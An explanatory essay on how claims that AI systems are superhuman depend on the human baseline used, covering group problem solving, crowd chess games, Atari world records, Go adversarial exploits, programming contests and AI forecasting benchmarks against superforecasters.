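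Beating the best member is harder than beating the average member, and nominal groups can't do it on a task like this because their score is their best member's score. Groups of three, four and five did equally well, and all did better than pairs. An AI system that matched the groups of five would therefore have a human-equivalent group size of three. The problems suit groups unusually well because a member who spots a flaw in someone's logic can demonstrate it.

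When a group can't easily tell who is right, it may do worse than its best member would alone. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports this in teams of AI agents working on exercises from human group psychology, such as ranking items by their usefulness to people stranded at sea. The teams matched or beat their average member but fell short of their best one. Process loss therefore occurs in AI teams too, so an AI team needs its own measured score, just as a human committee does.

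### Are some groups better at everything?

If groups that do well at one task also do well at most others, a single test could identify strong groups to serve as the human baseline for many tasks. Anita Woolley and colleagues reported evidence of such a pattern in 2010, in an experiment summarised in *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024). Groups of three took five tests that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups. This "collective intelligence factor" had a correlation of 0.52 with performance on a more complex task, but only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members took more equal turns in conversation and were better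 at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also did better, which Woolley attributes to women's higher average scores on the eye test.

Critics doubt that the factor is so general. Credé and Howardson reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor with much influence across a wide range of group tasks. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that Woolley and affiliated researchers had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but that every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least in part. Across eight samples, the factor's average correlation with other group tasks was 0.26, half the original figure. In the few samples that measured members' average intelligence, its correlation with those tasks was only 0.06, although three earlier meta-analyses had put it at about 0.28. Roughly 80% of the studies were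 too small to detect the effects reliably.

Woolley's team responded with a much larger analysis of 22 of its own studies, covering 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. One factor again explained 44% of the variation. That result is unlikely to be a statistical fluke within the team's own set of tests, but the analysis left out studies that used other tests, where most of the failures had occurred. In a 2024 experiment, Rowe and colleagues gave different tests to 29 small groups of students and found that two factors fitted better than one, though that sample is far too small to settle the matter.

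Even if Woolley is right, the factor ranks groups against each other and doesn't show how much any group outperforms its own members working alone. Woolley also accepts that the best way of working varies with the task. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, she writes that groups generate ideas best when their members work fairly independently, but have to combine what they know to make a hiring decision. For now, an evaluator who wants a group baseline has to measure groups on the task in question.

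### The World at the chessboard

Two famous chess games tested much larger groups against a single champion. In 1999 Kasparov, still world champion, played one game over the internet against "the World", a team whose moves anyone could vote on. More than 50,000 people took part. Each side had a day per move, and four young players recommended moves to the voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

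The typical voter would have lost to Kasparov quickly, so the World played far above the level of its average member. The voters found a good analyst and mostly deferred to her, so voting alone doesn't explain the result. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of the four advisers, suggested a new idea at move 10, and the vote followed her recommendations at almost every move for the next forty. She drew on analysis from an online forum where strong players compared variations and checked them with computers. The arrangement was fragile, and at move 58 the voters chose a different move because a delayed email kept Krush's recommendation from reaching them in time. Kasparov also later admitted to reading the forum, an advantage he would not have had against a closed team.

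In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, played a game on Chess.com against a team of more than 143,000 people, called the World. They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are of little use. After six weeks the World forced a draw by repeating the position.

The World's improvement from a loss to a draw between the two games doesn't show that crowds have got better at chess, because some voters in the second game may have used chess programs. By 2025, free programs could beat Carlsen easily. Chess.com's fair-play rules forbid using them, but nobody could supervise 143,000 people at home. Even a modest number of cheats could swing a vote, because they would tend to choose the same move. If 20% of voters copied a program's move and the rest split evenly among five others, each of those would get 16% and the program's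 move would win. The draw may have come from human judgement alone, but a single game played under these conditions can't establish that.

### Firms, states and markets

If organised groups can do what no person can, superhuman optimizers may have existed for centuries. AI Impacts makes a careful version of this case. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any one doctor could. Firms divide work among specialists, and teaching newcomers a method takes less effort than letting each one rediscover it. Colleagues also catch each other's errors, as Shaw's students did. But the experiments behind the case mostly involve small groups working for an hour or so on puzzles, mazes or vocabulary tests, so they are weak evidence about a company with a hundred thousand staff.

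Others go further. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's computers as part of it and argues that organisations have goals and a great deal of optimization power. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video by Robert Miles, describes the view that companies are already misaligned superintelligences, since they pursue profit and outperform individuals across many tasks. Some people who hold this view want companies under much tighter control, while others point out how much wealth companies have created.

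Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that organisations are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But he expects that if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it would have played little better than its strongest player and would have lost to the world champion. He cites Kasparov's chess win over the World team as a similar case. On this view, an organisation can do more work and cover more subjects than one person, but each step is still limited by the insight of its individual members. It also can't think faster than they do, and adding researchers to a problem brings diminishing returns.

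Laughlin's results count against the strongest form of this reply. His groups of three chose better experiments, trial by trial, than the best of three people working alone, so discussion can improve the individual steps too. But larger groups did no better than groups of three, which gives little reason to expect a thousand employees to reason a thousand times better than one. The airliner is also a larger concession than it may seem, because an engineer working alone would not live long enough to design a modern one. For that objective, the firm is superhuman by any ordinary standard, even if each of its steps is commonplace.

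Much of the dispute disappears once both sides state the objective and the reference class. Boeing is superhuman at designing aircraft compared with one engineer, but no company is superhuman in Bostrom's sense, which covers virtually every domain. The AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser objected to counting organisations as intelligences because they are less versatile than people. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places companies closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but notes that he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

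People still disagree about whether groups are better strategists than their members. Yudkowsky argues that a person can often see a better plan for a company than the one it is following, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Executives protect their own careers, and departments pursue conflicting goals. States have the same problems. They can vaccinate a whole population but may still blunder into a war that many of their own officials opposed.

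Markets are better at combining what people know. Yudkowsky accepts that the share prices of large companies are efficient in his sense, even though the companies themselves aren't. A share price often falls right after a company does something stupid, so the traders saw the mistake that the management missed. Companies could run internal prediction markets to use this knowledge, but very few do, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. These markets also work best on questions that will soon be answered, such as whether a product will ship by June. Traders betting on a ten-year strategy would have to wait a decade to be paid, and Yudkowsky knows of no method that pools people's strategic judgement as well as prediction markets pool their forecasts.

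## What happened in games and contests when the human side was stronger?

Games show most clearly how a stronger human baseline changes a verdict, because many systems were compared with weak human players first and stronger ones later. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari console games from the screen image and the score. The human baseline was one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about twenty rounds of up to five minutes each. DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's score in 29 of the games, and DeepMind called this "human-level control".

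### One tester and the world records

Atari scores range from a few points to millions, so researchers put them on a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent − random)/(human − random)

Random button-pressing gets 0% and the tester gets 100%. Anything above 100% came to count as superhuman.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) converted human world records for 58 games to this scale, where the tester's score is 100%. The median record was about 4,400%, compared with a median of 200% for Rainbow, a leading agent of the time. When they set the world record as 100% instead, their own improved version of Rainbow had a median of 3.1% and beat the record in four games.

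The effect is easy to see in single games. The scores below come from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced a later version of an agent called Dreamer. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula to those scores.

| Game | Random | Tester | World record | Dreamer | On the tester's scale | On the record scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 251,916 | 10,977 | 156% | 4% |
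| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | 384 | 1,330% | 44% |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 8,647 | 26,010 | 4,960% | 306% |

Dreamer is superhuman at Alien when compared with the tester but a beginner when compared with the record. A huge score in one game, such as Assault, can also raise an average enough to hide many poor scores. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) therefore recommends capping each game's score at 100% of the record. Over the full set of games, Dreamer averages 3,381% of the tester's score and 74% of the record, but only 38% of the record with the cap. DeepMind's MuZero averages 3,054%, 66% and 34% on the same measures. The tester averages 13% of the record, so Dreamer is about three times as good as the tester by the capped average, compared with 34 times as good by the average based on the tester's scores.

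*Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) counted broken records instead. Its agent, LBC, beat 24 records in 57 games, compared with 18 for DeepMind's Agent57 and 16 for its successor MEME. By this count LBC was superhuman in fewer than half the games, although its average on the tester's scale was above 10,000%. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, reports that LBC averaged 76.67% of the record and concludes that no agent had yet reached 80%.

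World records are a demanding baseline, though, because each one is the best result from everyone who ever tried seriously. Many record holders also played for hours, while most papers stopped the agent after 5 or 30 minutes. In an easy game such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, raising the limit from 5 to 30 minutes multiplies the score by six. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit for this reason. They also made the console repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time to stop it from memorising a sequence of moves, a handicap the record holders didn't face. But Rainbow trained on 200 million frames per game, which is about 926 hours of play, compared with the tester's two hours.

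The human players and the agents had slightly different objectives. Many agents trained on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so a large bonus counted no more in training than a single point. In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. Its weak score partly reflects the training target its designers gave it.

Researchers still disagree about how to label the tester's scores. Toromanoff and colleagues call them a "beginner" baseline, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) calls them "expert" because the player was a professional. Both labels have some basis, since testing games was the player's job but two hours is very little practice. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the scores as fixed reference values, eleven years after DeepMind published them.

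*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a newer benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, states its baseline much more carefully. Ten members of the public try each game in person. For each level, the designers rank the people who finish by how few actions they used and take the upper-median player as the baseline, such as the third of five, so one person's lucky run can't set the standard. But the ranking leaves out people who never finish the level, so the baseline is a typical successful player, who is stronger than a typical member of the public.

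### Champions, teams and the public

Go programs took about thirty years to pass from the bottom of the human range to the top. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* estimates that they were better than beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016. A later version won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without a loss, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, three games to none.

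At the same event, five Chinese professionals played one game against AlphaGo as a team, discussing their moves, and lost by resignation. This raised the human baseline from a champion to a team. The result shows that AlphaGo's lead was larger than any modest gain from teamwork, but one game is too little evidence to estimate that gain. AlphaGo's sixty wins in sixty games are consistent with a professional having up to about a 5% chance of winning each game. Even if discussion had tripled that chance, the team would still have lost 85% of the time.

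An early version of OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, lost to professionals in August 2018. In April 2019 an improved version beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. Days later OpenAI let the public play against it for a long weekend, in an event called Arena. By OpenAI's count, the system played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. It lost the other 42 games, to 29 different teams.

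OG were surely better at Dota than most of those 29 teams, but OG had two games to find a weakness and the public had thousands. Thirteen of the 42 wins went to teams that had already won once, which suggests that some teams had found a way to win that they could repeat. If the AI had lost games by chance, with the same probability of about 1 in 173 each time, a given team would have won two in a row only about once in 30,000 tries. Some of the repeat winners were simply stronger than average, but that probably doesn't explain so many repeat wins. Arena also used the same restricted game as the OG match, with 17 of Dota's more than one hundred characters, so neither result covers the full game.

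DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, never clearly beat the very best players. In matches shown in January 2019, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a strong professional, by five games to none. That version could see all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. A version that had to use the camera then lost to Komincz live. In October 2019, DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a camera-using version with tighter limits on its speed placed above 99.8% of ranked players on the official European server.

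That percentile still leaves many people above it. If 100,000 people have a rank, 0.2% of them is 200 people. AlphaStar's ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275 depending on which of the game's three races it played, and the best professionals were rated several hundred points higher. The result supports DeepMind's claim of "Grandmaster level", the name of the server's top league, but it would not support a claim to have beaten the world champion.

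### Average strength and exploitability

The Arena losses illustrate the difference between a system's average strength and its exploitability. Average strength is the expected result over some mix of opponents. Exploitability depends on the single worst opponent for that system:

exploitability(π) = v − min u(π, σ)

Here π is the system's way of playing, u(π, σ) is its average result against an opponent σ, the minimum runs over all possible opponents, and v is the result that perfect play would guarantee. Suppose someone plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. This player breaks even against opponents who choose at random, as a perfect player would, but loses 40% of rounds and wins 30% against someone who always plays paper. With one point at stake per round, the exploitability is 0.1 points.

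Researchers can't test a Go program against every possible opponent, but they can train another program to search for one that beats it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary trained by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo, and could see what KataGo's network would play in any position. Its training took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

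The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. A visit is roughly one position examined during the search for a move. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

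The adversary plays Go badly. Amateurs beat it easily, but it beats KataGo, which in turn beats the amateurs. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes how the adversary wins. It builds a small safe group inside KataGo's territory, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring of stones, and then loosely surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere. It often puts its chance of winning above 99% until a move or two before it loses the whole ring.

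David Wu, who wrote KataGo, proposed an explanation in the discussion of that post. A stone's "liberties" are the empty points next to it, and a connected group is captured when it has none left. Wu thinks the network counts liberties by passing a running total from each stone to its neighbours. This works for a branching chain, but around a closed ring the total can circulate and include the same liberties twice. Large rings probably matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training against itself put little pressure on KataGo to learn a better method.

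Wu's team began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and its win rate rose back to 47%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others against new adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Defence | KataGo's or the new program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
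|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The other tricks were all variations on the ring. The result in the last row is evidence against part of Wu's explanation. He had blamed a network design that passes information only between neighbouring points, but the new program used a vision transformer, which doesn't have that limit. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training is responsible, though they don't rule out that another design would do better.

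The defences partly worked. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Each defence also stopped the attacks it had been trained against, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a program that nobody can beat without a lot of computing. As of 2024, though, an attacker could beat all three defences, often using a small fraction of the defender's computing.

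Adam Gleave, who helped lead both studies, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team had started using the phrase "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Both phrases are more accurate than plain "superhuman" because the reader knows which statistic the claim uses.

In games with hidden information, average strength can also be a poor guide to how exploitable a program is. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that card-game agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against a program trained to exploit them, though with only one training run for each. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes the opposite trade-off in Obscuro, a program for a version of chess in which players can't see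 most of the enemy's pieces. Obscuro is designed to play in a way that no opponent can exploit, and it doesn't model the person it faces. It sometimes takes a gamble that is right against a perfect opponent but needless against a weak one. A program built to beat weak players might therefore do better against them than Obscuro.

### A human with a search algorithm behind them

People can learn the ring trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

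This may not count as a human beating the machine, since a search algorithm found the weakness. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* thought the title misleading for that reason. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and that a player who wins by using a flaw their computer found in Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening has still beaten Carlsen. The commenter answered that the win would be doubtful if the player had put millions of questions to a perfect simulation of Carlsen and trained a program on the answers.

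Help before the game and help during it should probably be separate cases. Pelrine, who had help beforehand, still had to understand the trick and adapt it to each position, as a student does with a teacher's advice. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) models a weaker player who receives an occasional move from a champion-strength program during play, and treats this as cheating. In an ordinary contest it is, because the program chooses those moves for the player.

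The human baseline should depend on the claim. Pelrine's wins refute the claim that people can't beat KataGo, since real opponents prepare and use whatever tools they have, but they don't bear on the narrower claim that KataGo plays better Go than any unprepared person. The contest was also lopsided because Pelrine could learn from KataGo's past games, while KataGo stayed the same from one game to the next. A human champion who lost a ring of stones this way would be unlikely to fall for it again the next day.

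### Measuring the size of the lead

The Elo system turns game results into ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, 400 points gives 91% and 800 points gives 99%. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without human games, at 5,185 and the version that had won the 60 online games at 4,858. The 327-point gap gives an expected score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against that version.

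Elo measures margin well while both sides still win some games. At a gap of 800 points the weaker side scores about one point in a hundred games, and at 1,200 points about one in a thousand, so a short match can't distinguish these gaps. Researchers estimate them through a chain of intermediate programs, which assumes that strength is a single quantity. Results in Go contradict that assumption. Wang's adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, which it had never trained against. One member of the team calculated that winning 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would imply a rating of about 3,250, within the world's top 250. Yet the same team member, who described himself as a weak amateur, could beat the adversary.

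Ratings from different pools of players don't share a scale either. Carlsen's highest official rating is 2,882, and some computer lists put the best chess programs above 3,600, but those programs got their ratings mostly by playing each other. A program's strength settings are even less comparable to human ratings. Stockfish 18, which *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) calls the strongest chess engine, lets its user choose a target Elo. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) explains that Stockfish lowers its strength by searching less deeply and adding random bias to its choice of move. People make different kinds of mistakes, so beating Stockfish set to 2,000 is not the same as beating a person rated 2,000.

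Handicaps measure a chess engine's lead over humans more directly. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that when computers first beat the champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to make humans the stronger side again, and that the handicap needed for an even match has since grown to about 2.4 pawns. In 2016 the engine Komodo gave the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura a different head start in each of four games and still won the match 2.5 to 1.5.

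More recently, the volunteers behind the engine Leela Chess Zero have trained versions to play with missing pieces. Starting without a knight, conventionally worth about three pawns, Leela has won most of its blitz games against several grandmasters, including Nakamura. Blitz gives each player only a few minutes, and grandmasters do better against such odds when they have longer to think. The special training also matters. A side that starts a knight down is almost certainly lost against perfect replies, so an engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing between moves. Leela's odds versions learned to choose moves that people find hard to answer. The size of the handicap an engine can overcome therefore depends on the time limit and on whether it plays to exploit people, as well as on its general strength.

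In Go, the weaker player usually gets extra stones at the start as a handicap. In January 2018 Tencent's program FineArt gave the champion, Ke Jie, two stones and won. Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and also won. Measured by these handicaps, the best programs are at least two stones better than the champion but at least nine stones worse than an amateur who knows their weakness.

In a solved game, researchers know the result of perfect play and can compare players against it. In 2007, a Canadian team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts, on the 64-square board, is a draw if neither side errs. Marion Tinsley, the champion for most of four decades, lost fewer than ten serious games in that time. He made so few mistakes that even a perfect program could have won few games against him, which left almost no room for a machine to be better.

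The limit can also apply to exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win from a player. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved two-player limit poker, which has fixed bet sizes. A perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of the standard bet per hand from their program, too little to notice in a lifetime of play.

Chess is still unsolved. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) points out that engines can measure other players' mistakes precisely but don't supply the true answer. Endgames with seven pieces or fewer are an exception, since databases give the result of perfect play for every such position. For the full game, the growing handicap shows only that top humans are at least two or three pawns short of perfect play, and they may be much further away.

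### Programming contests

Programming contests give AI systems and the best human entrants the same problems and a time limit. In the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading contest for universities, each team of three students had five hours and one shared computer to solve 12 problems. An automatic judge ran each submitted program on hidden tests. The best of the 139 teams solved 11 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

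The system also beat the pooled score of the entire field. There was one problem that no human team solved, so the 139 teams together solved 11, the same number as the winning team alone. Few AI results pass a comparison this demanding. But the competitors were students, not professional programmers with a week to work on the problems, and they worked in teams of three that could not share ideas with each other.

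OpenAI's system competed in a separate AI track with the same five hours and the same judge. It combined GPT-5 with an experimental model that chose which programs to submit. Eleven solutions were right the first time, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. Human teams may also resubmit, with a 20-minute penalty for each wrong attempt on a problem they eventually solve. The large difference was in computing power, because each team of three students shared one computer while OpenAI could generate many candidate programs at once. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much computing power this took.

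ICPC problems have right answers, so a perfect score doesn't show how much better a system could do. The Japanese company AtCoder avoids this in its heuristic contests by setting optimization problems, such as moving robots around a grid in as few steps as possible, that nobody expects to solve perfectly in the time allowed. Entrants write a program that searches for a good solution, and a better result always earns a higher score.

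In July 2025 AtCoder invited the twelve best human competitors of the past year to a ten-hour final in Tokyo, and OpenAI entered a system as a guest. Przemysław Dębiak came first, scoring about 9.5% higher than OpenAI's system, which came second. AtCoder ran all the submitted programs on the same hardware, but this did not equalise the computing that OpenAI used to write its entry. The system beat eleven of the twelve finalists, so it counted as superhuman if the baseline was the typical finalist, but not if it was the champion.

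In January 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that its ALE-Agent had won a regular four-hour AtCoder contest in December 2025 against 804 entrants, at a computing cost of about $1,300. Anyone can enter these contests, so the field was much larger than in the July final but far less selective. ALE-Agent's results had also varied from one problem to the next, and an earlier version had placed 154th and 21st in two contests earlier in 2025.

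## Do AI forecasters beat individuals, crowds and superforecasters?

A forecast can't be scored until the event happens, but nobody can look up the answer beforehand. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political and economic experts and checking them against what happened. As Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the experts did barely better than "dart-throwing chimps". Tetlock later found a small group of people who were consistently good at forecasting, and called them superforecasters. Credentialed experts are therefore a weak baseline for an AI system, and the demanding human baselines in forecasting are superforecasters and crowds.

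### The Brier score

Many comparisons use the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts. For n questions,

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²]/n

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives 80% to a strike that happens, 30% to an election upset that doesn't and 60% to a trade deal that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so the Brier score is 0.16. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

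If an event's true chance is c and the forecaster says p, the expected squared error is

(p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true chance, so exaggerating doesn't improve the expected score. The second term depends only on the question, so skill can't reduce it. It is zero for a certain outcome and 0.25 for a coin toss.

Because of that second term, evaluators can compare forecasters fairly only on the same questions. A poor forecaster who says 20% for events with a true chance of 2% can expect to score 0.052, which is better than the 0.24 expected for someone who gives exactly the right chance for events at 40%. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, cites an average of 0.146 for groups of superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a survey of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives 0.081 for superforecasters, but on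 another set of questions, so the second group may have been no better than the first.

### Four papers from 2024

In 2024, four papers reported that language models could forecast about as well as people, or better. The boldest was *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, by Phan and colleagues, and a social media thread about it had more than half a million views within two days. In September, FutureSearch published a rebuttal of all four papers. FutureSearch disclosed a conflict of interest, since simple programs that forecast at a superhuman level would make much of its work obsolete, but most of its objections are easy to check.

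Some criticisms were about claims worded more strongly than the results supported. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions and reported that it was not statistically different from a human crowd's. They counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so a score as high as 0.271 would count as equivalent, even though always saying 50% scores 0.25. The same margin would make superforecaster groups, at 0.146, equivalent to the combined forecast of everyone on the public site Good Judgment Open, at 0.195.

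FutureSearch thought far better of *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi and colleagues, and objected mainly to its title and abstract. The abstract says the system "nears" the crowd, but the system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, a gap of 0.03, and the paper calls a gap above 0.02 a large margin.

*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, by Hsieh and colleagues, used a weak human baseline. It compared an AI system with prices on the prediction market Manifold for questions that would resolve within two weeks, and FutureSearch suspected that few people had traded on many of these questions. The AI system also had an unfair advantage because the market prices dated from 15 April 2024, while it made its forecasts at an unspecified later date, when more information was available. Hsieh and colleagues relied on Google's date filter to hide the newer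 pages, but that filter is unreliable.

This kind of leakage is a risk in any retrospective test, or backtest, where the AI forecasts events whose outcomes other people already know. FutureSearch also reported contaminated data in the paper by Phan and colleagues, whose result was fragile in any case. On 177 resolved questions, their system scored 0.0934 and the Metaculus crowd 0.0952. Over all 177 questions, that gap adds up to a squared error of 0.32, which is less than the 0.81 that a single forecast of 10% adds if the event happens. The system's raw forecasts, at 0.0999, were worse than the crowd's. They beat the crowd's only after Platt scaling, a correction that uses a fitted curve to push probabilities towards or away from 50%, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd. Halawi then tried the system on other questions and could not reproduce the result.

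FutureSearch proposed a stricter standard, under which a superhuman forecaster must consistently beat the crowd forecast on many randomly selected questions from a good platform. A reader objected that the crowd forecast is already superhuman. FutureSearch answered that a few people do about as well as the crowd, and that the papers had chosen this comparison. The objection has some merit, because Metaculus' crowd forecast has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. An AI system could therefore beat nearly everyone on the site and still fail FutureSearch's test. In 2024, FutureSearch estimated that AI could beat average and even experienced forecasters, but was very unlikely to be close to the crowd or the top 2% of individuals.

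Later backtests were more careful. The developers of AIA Forecaster reported a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median on the same resolved questions, and found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* calls this the best of the retrospective parity claims, but not conclusive. Even a rare leak could matter a lot if it contains the answer, and the reported lead was only 0.003.

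### ForecastBench and the superforecaster median

ForecastBench avoids this problem because it asks only about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs the benchmark. Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. One might ask whether a price will have risen by a given date. The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These often concern one-off events and may need more judgement.

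ForecastBench's human reference point comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. It scores the median of their forecasts on each question, which is different from scoring a typical superforecaster. For example, suppose three people forecast three events, all of which happen.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 80% | 30% | 0.18 |
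| Second person | 30% | 90% | 80% | 0.18 |
| Third person | 80% | 30% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Median forecast | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.04 |

Each person makes one bad mistake, but on a different question, so the median avoids all three. An AI system that scored 0.10 would beat every one of these people but lose to their median. The median's advantage is smaller when people make the same mistakes, but an AI system that matches the superforecaster median is probably better than most of the superforecasters whose forecasts went into it.

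Superforecasters were still clearly ahead in October 2025, with a median score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the leading language model (lower is better). AI systems had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on the benchmark in about a year. From the trend at the time, the institute projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

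Parity seems to have come a few months before that date. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute tested whether Cassi was as accurate as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

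A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal. A biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time will typically give six heads in ten tosses. But a fair coin gives six or more heads 38% of the time, so that result wouldn't reveal the bias. The institute is therefore right to say "likely", and its post says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

Harford reports scores on the benchmark's public index of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and over 61 for language models without special tuning. Perfect forecasts would score 100, and always answering 50% would score 50. Harford describes the index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which implies a Brier score of about 0.097 for both superforecasters and the best AI systems, and 0.138 for ordinary people. The index is unreliable for tracking progress. *The copier line*, an analysis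 of the benchmark's scores, found that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the index was rescaled, although their underlying score had not changed.

AI systems did especially well on the dataset questions, where they had matched the superforecasters by May 2026. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. On market questions, Cassi and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecaster median in July, which no AI system had done before. The dataset result is less surprising than the market result, since a program can look up far more data than a person can.

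### A two-year-old human baseline

Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts by superforecasters and owns the trademark on the word, objects to ForecastBench's comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the AI systems keep improving, while the superforecasters' score comes from one exercise in July 2024. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that today's systems answer none of the questions the superforecasters answered, which the institute confirmed.

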